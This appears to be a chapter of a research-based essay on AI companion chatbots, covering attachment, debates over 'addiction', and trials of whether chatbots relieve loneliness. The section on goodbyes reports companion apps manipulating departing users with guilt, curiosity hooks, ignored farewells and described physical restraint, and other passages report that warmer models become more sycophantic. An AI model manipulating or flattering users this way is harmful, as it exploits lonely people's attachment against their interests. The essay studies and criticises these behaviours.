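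- **The wish to understand and predict.** "It's annoyed with me" is a simpler theory of an erratic chatbot than anything about probabilities.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack it are readier to find it in things that aren't human.

In 2008, Epley and other colleagues tested whether people who lack company anthropomorphise more. Lonelier people were more likely to credit gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, with minds and intentions. In another experiment, people who had just watched a film clip about a man stranded alone on an island described pets as more thoughtful and considerate than people who had watched other clips did. The samples were small, but Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found the link with loneliness again in 2016. They also found that people anthropomorphised less after thinking about somebody close to them.

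If the theory holds for chatbots, lonely users should see the software as more human and become attached to it more easily. That may be one reason why AI friendship and loneliness went together in Gallup's survey. In one study covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, users who anthropomorphised a chatbot and thought it empathetic were also more attached to it. That is a correlation, though, and people may also come to see a chatbot as more human because they have grown fond of it.

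### Company from a screen

Long before chatbots, people grew attached to radio and television hosts who couldn't hear them. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how hosts spoke to their audiences as if to friends, and how audiences came to feel that they knew the hosts. They called this a parasocial relationship. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which an unnamed woman talked to the listener as if he were her sweetheart. He could switch her off, but he couldn't change what she said next. Horton and Wohl thought such bonds were harmless for most people, who also had ordinary company, but worried about people who used them as a substitute for it.

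Later psychologists asked whether these bonds help satisfy the need to belong. Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg (2009) called favourite television programmes "social surrogates". Participants reported turning to these programmes when lonely and feeling less lonely while watching. In an experiment, thinking about a threat to a close relationship usually lowered people's mood and self-esteem and made them feel rejected. Writing about a favourite programme protected them from these effects, but writing about one they merely happened to watch did not.

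Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles (2005) used the term "social snacking" for looking at photographs of loved ones or rereading their letters. These reminders seem to ease the need for company for a while, as a snack eases hunger until the next meal. Experiments that last an hour can't show whether somebody could live on such reminders in place of company.

A chatbot offers more than a photograph or a sitcom. Suppose the woman who lies awake over her job puts on an old comedy. The familiar characters may cheer her up, but they can't ask what her manager said. A chatbot responds to what she types and, if it has a memory, can bring the subject up again the next day. It also adapts to her, for example by dropping jokes about work if she dislikes them. She can talk to it at any hour without having to return the favor, whereas a friend who listens at midnight may need her to listen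 next week.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that treats AI companions as a new kind of parasocial bond, because they simulate reciprocity and memory. It is much easier to feel known by a chatbot than by the Lonesome Gal, because her listeners all heard the same words, while a chatbot's user gets replies that nobody else gets.

### The chatbot as an attachment figure

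Attachment theory began with infants, who seek out a parent when frightened and play more boldly when one is near. Researchers later extended it to adult relationships. In the theory, four markers distinguish an attachment from just liking somebody or seeing them often: the person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, suffers when they are apart, turns to the figure for comfort in distress (a "safe haven"), and gets enough security from the figure to go out and do other things (a "secure base").

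*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four features of attachment: they seek closeness, are distressed by separation, turn to the companion for comfort, and use it as a secure base for exploring the world. In interviews, 14 Replika users described daily conversations, and some kept the app open while they worked. Surveyed Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Some users have grieved when a company changed a product. People report relief after talking to a companion, which De Freitas attributes to "feeling heard". As evidence of a secure base, he cites studies in which users also felt more connected to other people, but he concedes that this evidence is the most tentative.

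De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects, which can surpass people in some respects. Unlike a friend, an AI companion is always available, reliably validates what the user feels and doesn't seem to judge. He compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features that he expects to strengthen attachment or the urge to give care, and only AI companions have all seven.

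The claim is plainly right about availability, but his own evidence gives it less support on the strength of the bonds. Even Replika users, who chose a companion app and kept using it, put family first and expected to mourn a lost pet more than a lost AI companion. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they were asked about, including colleagues and strangers. The contrast suggests that a fluent, patient listener isn't enough by itself to make people attached, although Replika users may also have been more ready to form a bond when they signed up.

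Other psychologists doubt that the bond is attachment. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of chatbots and robots against strict definitions. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports their finding that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies fall short of showing true attachment. Their set of studies was small and they did not claim it was complete, but the objection also applies to De Freitas's case, since he takes the four markers from different studies of different users. Someone who opens Replika every night might be seeking a safe haven or might just enjoy it.

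The dispute matters less for the milder claim that people turn to chatbots for comfort and miss them afterwards. Below, "attachment" has this looser meaning.

### What designers can change

Companies decide how much a chatbot resembles a companion. Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue in *Tool or Companion?* that designers who give a system warmth and a personality encourage users to anthropomorphise it and erode the distinction between tool and companion. A persona gives the user a character to grow fond of, and memory gives that character a past, as it did for Evan Ratliff's Kyle.

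Agreement may matter as much. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of short exchanges, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Training can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and endorse what they already think. Participants in *Silicon sycophants* enjoyed praise they knew was empty, and users who don't know the praise is empty have even less reason to resist it.

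Some design choices take effect when a person tries to leave. In 2025, Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose their characters, chats and memories, and "the love that we shared" (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

### When the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in between 11% and 23% of conversations on three systems, and in more than half of the longest ones. Users don't need to say goodbye to a spreadsheet, so the habit is a sign that they apply social rules to the chatbot. The goodbye also signals to the software that the user is about to leave.

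The researchers tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this exchange 200 times per app and sorted the replies. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something worth staying for, or implied that the companion would suffer. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the farewell, or described holding the user back by force.

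At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. None appeared in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

De Freitas and colleagues connect the difference to business models, because the other five apps earn more when people stay longer. That is plausible, but the audit can't show whether anyone at these companies planned the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character from a melodrama may cling to the user because the language model is continuing the melodrama. Even if nobody planned such replies, a company could notice them and choose not to change them.

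To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie sent each person a randomly assigned reply, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Every manipulative reply kept them longer. The most effective was a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The least effective was a plea that Jessie existed only for the user and needed them to stay, which kept people for 42 seconds.

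In the statistical analysis, curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the pushier replies, but enjoyment explained neither. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were courteous. One participant, whom Jessie "grabbed" by the arm, offered to talk again after eight in the evening. Another was blunter and wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

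In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. Compared with people who saw a neutral goodbye, those who saw the grab or the plea were much more inclined to give up the app, while those who saw the hint were no more inclined to. The hint was also the tactic that kept people longest, so a company has little reason to drop it.

De Freitas later proposed that such pleas exploit people's desire to care for somebody who seems to need it, as well as their desire for comfort from an attachment figure. A user who leaves a distressed companion would then be both losing a comfort and abandoning a dependant. This would qualify the idea that users don't have to give a chatbot anything back, but the experiments don't yet support it. Guilt explained none of the extra time, and the neediest message was the least effective. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the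 pull might be stronger after a year. The only test of conversation length compared 5 minutes with 15, using just the hint, and found no difference.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that varied how "relationship-seeking" a model was. This meant how much it showed personality and humour, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own, confided in users and took an interest in them.

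The researchers could have written instructions telling the model to be friendly or formal, but participants might have talked it out of them. They changed its internal workings instead. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they added another list of numbers, a steering vector *v*, multiplied by a dose λ:

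new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

To find the vector *v*, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one businesslike. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the businesslike one more likely. A dose of +1 produced the warmest version in the trial, −1 produced the coldest, and 0 left the model unchanged.

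The trial ran in spring 2025 with adults chosen to match the British population in age, gender and race. Of the 2,028 who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each person was randomly assigned to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and to a model with or without summaries of their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

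The table compares the warm versions (doses above 0) with the cold ones (doses below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
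| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

So warmth does cause attachment, though the effects are mostly modest. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were highest at a warmth of around +0.5, and people took to the model less at +1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at +0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. Ordinary assistants were therefore moving towards the level at which people grew most attached.

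The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because the warm versions lost some of their appeal and partly because people had begun to like the cold ones more. As the weeks passed, participants in every group felt less understood, yet sadder when each week's conversations ended. The sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Most of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

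At the end, the researchers announced that the servers would shut down and let participants either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay. 44% chose to say goodbye. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to the model only once, although people were not randomly assigned to the trials. On average, warm versions did not draw more goodbyes than cold ones, because the coldest version also drew many. People who said goodbye to the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

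How much participants wanted to continue also depended on the topic. Those who had talked about emotional matters rated themselves 7.5 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future than those who had talked about policy. A single session had no reliable effect on this a month later.

The warm versions did little more for well-being than the cold ones. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or harm from warmth, at least on average and over a month. People's mood after each conversation was about 2.5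 points better with the warm versions, but this advantage shrank too.

Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than conversations about policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy conversations slightly improved emotional health and the emotional ones left it unchanged, but people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, so this is tentative. The month-long trial didn't randomly assign any group to go without AI, so it can't establish whether a month of daily chatbot use is better or worse than none.

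Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of developing dependency, because their sadness at parting from the model rose while their liking for it fell. They interpret this pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which addiction researchers also describe in people who crave something they enjoy less and less. They estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional matters with a warm model instead of policy with a cold one, one more shows this pattern.

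The 23% figure needs careful interpretation because the classification uses only the direction of each change, so a small change counts the same as a large one. The group also includes people who argued about policy with a chatbot that gave curt replies. Liking for the warm versions fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, and they were still the more engaging versions at the end. It is also normal to feel a little sad when something ends, even a paid study.

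Giving the AI memory made little difference to most outcomes, though it did make the AI seem somewhat more like a friend. Even people whose model had no memory thought it remembered them better if it was warm, so warmth may supply much of the feeling of being known. In tests on standard benchmarks, the steered model's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, a wider range of settings than participants encountered. Participants with a warm model therefore probably had a more sycophantic one, and the trial can't separate their affection for a friendly manner from their affection for being told they were right.

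Over the month, participants with warm versions of the chatbot also became somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems in general are really conscious, by about 5 points, though most still thought they were not. A single session had no such effect. So anthropomorphism is partly a result of using a chatbot, as well as a reason for using one.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Psychiatry recognises few addictions to activities. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that, of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American one includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as needing more research, while the World Health Organization's includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Neither manual has a diagnosis for problematic chatbot use, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* confirms this for social chatbots.

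Researchers who use the word "addiction" usually rely on six components described by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience) and changes their mood (mood modification). The person needs more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feels bad without it (withdrawal). It interferes with the rest of their life (conflict), and they go back to it after trying to cut down (relapse).

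Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of addiction to different kinds of AI companion. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions, assign the AI a role in each, and mark any signs of addiction. Friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common of the ten roles. When the AI acted as a romantic partner, 38% of interactions showed mood modification and 15% showed attachment, the researchers' version of tolerance. Disruption of daily life was more common when the AI acted as a coach (25%), a guardian (19%) or a friend (17%).

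It is surprising that the sensible-sounding coach tops that list. One possible reason is that people talk to a coach about their work, goals and relationships, so their posts mention trouble in those areas whether or not the AI caused it. The percentages also describe interactions that people chose to post about, not users, and nobody examined the people who wrote the posts. The threshold for a sign was low. One person who sent an AI partner a picture of a burrito, then sat blushing and distracted at work, counted as showing both salience and mood modification, though anybody with a new crush might behave the same way.

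Shen and colleagues make a fuller case for the term "addiction". They analysed 334 Reddit entries and describe three types, in which people become absorbed in role-play, in an AI companion, or in endless questions and answers. Some people wrote that their use conflicted with the rest of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to stop. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". The collection can therefore show what such people go through, but not how common they are or whether a clinician would agree that they are addicted.

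People readily call themselves addicted. In an experiment with 824 adults, described by the newspaper To Vima, many Instagram users without real symptoms accepted that they were addicted after researchers suggested it. Something similar may happen with AI. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares young adults' views of their own dependence on AI with their answers on research scales. Those who considered themselves dependent disagreed, on average, with the items on the dependence scale. Either they meant something milder by "dependent", or the scale doesn't measure what bothers them.

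Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object that researchers copied scales of ChatGPT addiction from the criteria for substance use. They argue that a behaviour is addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and an inability to function normally, and that research on chatbots had not supplied it. They fear that the addiction label will lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, defend an addiction framework because they see a danger to vulnerable people, but their viewpoint article does not provide the missing evidence.

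The trial by Kirk and colleagues doesn't establish that "addiction" is the right word. In most addictions a stronger dose produces more dependence, but their warmest model put people off. The researchers think it may be more accurate to describe the risk as AI displacing healthier activities.

For most people attached to a chatbot, "addiction" is too strong a word. Many of those who worry about their use are better described as emotionally dependent, which means that they need the chatbot to manage their feelings and are distressed when it is unavailable. This term doesn't imply a disease. Some people do keep trying to stop and fail while their work, sleep or friendships suffer. Comparing their condition to gaming disorder is reasonable, and refusing to do so could leave them without help. However, a diagnosis places the problem in the user, when the chatbot's design can also contribute.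 People stayed six times as long with the chatbot Jessie because it said it had one more thing to tell them. They had met it only 15 minutes earlier, and a developer could have removed that line.

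## Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness?

The chatbot Jessie comes from an older set of experiments. In 2022, Julian De Freitas was working on a business-school case study about Replika when the company's investors told him that the app made its users less lonely. He built a caring chatbot, talked to it for 15 minutes a day and, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, felt better for it. He and three colleagues then tested the claim on other people.

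*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) first checked whether lonely people use such chatbots at all. It examined 3,201 conversations from Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008. Users openly expressed loneliness in about 5% of them, and those conversations typically lasted 23 minutes, compared with 10 for the rest. One user wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun". Loneliness also came up in 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and reviewers who mentioned it gave higher ratings. This may mean that the apps had helped them, or that lonely people are easier to please.

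### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

In April 2023 the researchers recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person spent 15 minutes in one of five ways: chatting with Jessie, a chatbot running on a version of GPT-3; chatting with the same software presented as a human; chatting with another participant; watching YouTube; or sitting alone without a device or pet. Before and afterwards, they answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment, on a scale of 0 to 100.

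| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented as AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues concluded that talking to Jessie, a chatbot, relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, and better than watching YouTube. Loneliness fell by a quarter of a standard deviation after participants talked to Jessie, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The chatbot also helped more than participants had expected.

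Did Jessie "work", then? It depends on what one subtracts:

- Compared with how the same people felt beforehand, loneliness fell by 6.8 points.
- Compared with doing nothing, the benefit was 6.8 + 4.9 = 11.7 points.
- Compared with YouTube, it was 6.8 − 3.1 = 3.7 points.
- Compared with another person, there was no benefit. The chatbot did about a third of a point worse.

All four answers come from the same 54 conversations. The chatbot looks best when compared with doing nothing, but two-fifths of that benefit comes from people feeling lonelier after 15 minutes alone with their thoughts. It looks worst against a conversation with a stranger who was also paid three dollars to take part.

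Two of these comparisons are also uncertain. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant after Jessie and just missed significance after YouTube, but that doesn't establish that one drop was larger than the other. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives Jessie's 3.7-point advantage over YouTube a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so it could be chance. The margin on the comparison with a person is between 6 and 7 points either way, so the experiment was too small to show whether Jessie was "on par with a human".

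The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension check. Most had wrongly answered one confusing question about the order of the questionnaires, and the results held when the researchers included them. The result for the group that believed Jessie was human is less reliable. Only 37% of those who chatted with the disguised chatbot believed it was human, and they were the loneliest group in the table at the start. People with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, whatever happens in between, so the drop of 9.9 points probably exaggerates the benefit of believing the partner was human.

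### "Feeling heard"

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that the chatbot helped by making people feel heard, that is, feel that somebody had understood their thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, in May 2024 they randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was a warm companion called Jessie. The second was a formal assistant that could discuss anything but offered no emotional response. The third declined every request except for help with grammar, unit conversion or simple arithmetic.

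Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with the companion and by 2.1 after the assistant, and hardly changed after the limited chatbot. People rated how heard they felt, for example whether the chatbot "put itself in my shoes". The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard could statistically account for about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference between the companion and the assistant in how much loneliness fell. Ratings of the chatbot's competence, such as whether it kept track of the conversation, accounted for less.

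This is good evidence that a caring manner relieves loneliness more than a formal one, because both versions used the same underlying model and people were assigned to them at random. The evidence that feeling heard explains the difference is weaker. Feeling heard was not randomly assigned, and people rated it after the conversation, along with their loneliness, so those who had just cheered up may have rated the chatbot more kindly. The limited chatbot was also a weak comparison, since 15 minutes with a program that only converts units offers little company.

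Asking people about loneliness before they chat might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 713 people and asked only at the end. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who had talked to the limited chatbot scored 36.9. The effect therefore doesn't depend on asking beforehand, though participants may still have guessed the study's purpose from the caring chatbot and the loneliness questionnaire.

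The version published in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds evidence that neither distraction nor confiding alone explains the benefit. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) describes a seminar at which De Freitas said that the chatbot had reduced loneliness more than journaling, which lets people confide without getting an answer. He also reported that the loneliest people gained most. That is encouraging, although people who start with high loneliness scores also have more room to improve.

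### A week of conversations

Relief after 15 minutes matters more if it lasts or builds up. In April 2024 the researchers had one group talk to Jessie for 15 minutes every day for a week. This version of Jessie used GPT-4 and kept a summary of what it had learned about each person. A comparison group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The analysis covered the people who completed all seven days, 314 in the chatbot group and 362 in the comparison group.

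Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that, so people did not seem to tire of the chatbot within a week. After their conversations, they were less lonely than the comparison group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant on three of the seven days.

By the next day, however, the relief had gone. The people who talked to Jessie began their daily sessions about as lonely as the comparison group, which averaged roughly 36 over the week. Both groups became less lonely at nearly the same rate, about 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. The comparison group only filled in a questionnaire, yet its loneliness fell by more than 8 points over the week, which is more than a conversation with Jessie achieved. Without that group, the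 decline among people who talked to Jessie could have been attributed to the chatbot.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), which is unsurprising because the chatbot task took 20 minutes and the other took less than two. Matching the groups on demographics didn't change the results. In his later paper on attachment, De Freitas describes the relief as "acute rather than durable" and says the benefits don't accumulate from one session to the next.

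### Two weeks with Sam or with a fellow student

In a 2026 study in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) measured how much of the effect on loneliness remained after two weeks. Their participants were 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones.

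The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks on Discord, a messaging app. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year. Some texted Sam, a chatbot designed to act like an ideal supportive friend by listening, validating feelings and asking follow-up questions. The rest wrote one sentence about their day. Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as lacking companionship, before the trial and on day 15, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

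Only the students who texted another student became significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness scores fell by around 9%, compared with around 2% both for students who texted the chatbot, Sam, and for those who kept a one-sentence journal. Students who texted Sam sent about as many messages as those who texted a person, eight to ten a day.

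Chatting with Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal. Li calls it a "digital painkiller", which treats the symptom for a while. In the week-long study, De Freitas and colleagues mostly asked people how they felt immediately after a conversation and found relief, whereas Li and colleagues asked about loneliness at the end of a fortnight and found no relief from the chatbot. Both results are what one would expect if the relief is gone by the next day.

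The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that being heard is what matters. When the researchers used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, Sam showed more empathy than the human partners did. Students showed less empathy to Sam than to one another. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a kind message during exams may mean more because the sender was busy. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them. Empathy in the text of a conversation is also different from the feeling of being heard, which depends partly on who seems to be listening.

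One of De Freitas's two objections to the comparison is that the human partners had met briefly in person before they began texting, which is impossible with Sam. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, also notes that this meeting may have helped to establish trust. How much of the 9% it explains is unknown, but a trial that paired students entirely online could show this.

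He also objects that it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li told Stephanie Hepburn, in an interview for *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a memory, so it could bring up a barbecue the student had mentioned days before. Forgetfulness is therefore unlikely to explain the result, especially since memory made little difference to most outcomes in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

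A better objection is that Sam may not resemble the products people use for company. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model even when it was new. Julia Freeland Fisher notes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that the researchers instructed Sam to make clear it wasn't a human peer and not to press students to confide. By contrast, a Replika "boyfriend" she tried sometimes insisted it was real and offered to introduce her to its mother. Such an app might well produce more attachment than Sam did, but it might not leave people less lonely. Warmer versions of the chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did not.

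Freeland Fisher also observes that the researchers arranged the human contact by finding each student a partner in the same year at the same university and telling both to write every day. Outside a trial, hardly anybody does this for a lonely student. The result is therefore better evidence for pairing students up than for telling them to stop using the app, since those who stop might have neither Sam nor a partner to talk to.

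### Other trials, other comparisons

A few other trials have lasted for weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness. Like Li's trial, which used a journal, this one compared the chatbot with a small daily activity, which is a stricter test than comparing it with doing nothing.

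Zhao and colleagues took away people's AI assistants and found that two weeks without them left people less lonely than one day without them. But the participants mostly used AI for work and had agreed to give it up for $40 a week, so the trial is weak evidence about people who depend on a companion app for company. It does show that people without a chatbot don't necessarily sit alone doing nothing.

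There is at least one contrary result. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes Chinese students with severe loneliness who improved after one, three and five months of using Replika. They were much lonelier than the Canadian students, who on average rarely felt lonely. Perhaps a chatbot does more for people who are lonelier to begin with.

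*Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) pools 122 randomised trials of many kinds of remedy and finds an average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations up to four weeks after the intervention. The companion Jessie outperformed the limited chatbot by the same amount, but Jessie's users answered within minutes of ending the conversation, and a benefit that lasts for days or weeks is harder to achieve.

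### People with fewer alternatives

A first-year student with hundreds of possible friends in the same building could realistically talk to another student instead of a chatbot, but for a widower who can't get out much, the realistic alternative may be television. He could benefit from a chatbot even if it relieves loneliness less than a person would, as long as it relieves it more than television does and doesn't replace his visitors. Dunn makes a similar point about her own trial and thinks AI companions could be valuable for isolated older people.

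Two reviews of studies in older adults seem to disagree. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of robots, voice assistants and other conversational systems. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, and no study found that it increased. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect on loneliness, although depression improved slightly, by 0.25 standard deviations.

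Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Satake and colleagues had too few good controlled studies, so they compared people's loneliness before and after using the technology. Loneliness fell in the questionnaire group of De Freitas's week-long study, so that group would have counted as a success by this method. Older people in such studies may also become less lonely because a researcher visits them, or because they volunteered when they were especially lonely.

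Gou and colleagues avoided this problem by including only randomised trials, but only three of their eight trials measured loneliness. The pooled estimate was a benefit of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 2.57 to a harm of 1.23. The effect was not significant, but the interval is so wide that these trials don't establish whether chatbots relieve loneliness, worsen it or make no difference.

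One of the three randomised trials appears to be a 12-week trial with 50 people who lived alone with chronic pain. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that both groups used a voice assistant twice a day, one of them with an enhanced routine. Loneliness fell significantly in the enhanced group. If talking to a voice assistant relieves loneliness, the ordinary routine may have relieved it too, and comparing the two groups would then hide most of the benefit.

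Hardly any of this research involved current chatbots. Gou and colleagues covered mostly companion robots and cognitive training, and only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model. In that study, older adults in China used ChatGPT or practised mindfulness. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* reports that the assignment wasn't random and that participants found ChatGPT robotic. It also reports that eight people completed the mindfulness condition but only four completed the ChatGPT condition, which is too few to support any conclusion about ChatGPT.

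A Japanese trial studied a more relevant group, 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and said they were lonely. Each had a small talking robot at home for four weeks. But *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* describes the robot as "operator-mediated", meaning that a person helped to run it. If participants felt better, part of the reason may be that they had human company through the robot.

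Heavy use by isolated people doesn't show that chatbots relieve loneliness either. The maker of ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, says its users average 50 interactions a day, but these include medication reminders, and a person can use something often without feeling less lonely. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that, among people with small social networks, intense chatbot use was associated with lower well-being, especially when they used the chatbot mainly for companionship. This correlation may arise because people who feel worse use chatbots more, but it doesn't support the hope that people with the fewest friends benefit most.

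For autistic adults, the most promising evidence is for chatbots used to practise conversation rather than for company. Researchers at Stanford developed Noora, a chatbot that presents a remark and gives feedback on the user's response. Axios reports that adults with autism who practised with it developed empathy skills that carried over into real conversations. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the study can't show whether Noora teaches more than a human tutor or a role-playing partner would. It also measured how people talked, and better conversation may not lead to more friends or less loneliness. An autistic adult who is content with how he talks, but lonely because other people are impatient with him, might want something other than practice.

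These studies rarely examine people with other disabilities as a separate group. The trial with people in chronic pain comes closest. Two of the trials that Gou and colleagues reviewed used a depression scale for people with dementia, but neither measured loneliness. Satake and colleagues excluded anyone with cognitive impairment. A chatbot could be especially useful to someone who is housebound or finds conversation exhausting, but it could also be especially harmful if relatives decided it was enough company and visited less often. Results from healthy students and online workers can't show which is more likely.

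### From one evening to the next

Relief after one conversation with a chatbot is a fairly good predictor of similar relief after the next. In De Freitas's week-long study, the benefit was steady over the last six days. That may be enough for someone who lies awake before a meeting with her manager, because she wants to get through the night and the meeting will be over by noon.

Feeling better after a chat is a poor guide to whether a person will be less lonely in two weeks. Sam's users felt less bad after their chats, but they ended the trial no less lonely than people who wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Feeling better also doesn't reliably predict that people will come back. When Li and colleagues left the chat rooms open for another week, 14% of Sam's users kept writing to it, compared with 33% of those with a human partner and 3% of the journal writers. More than a third of the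 students with a human partner had exchanged contact details by then, so some of them no longer needed the chat room.

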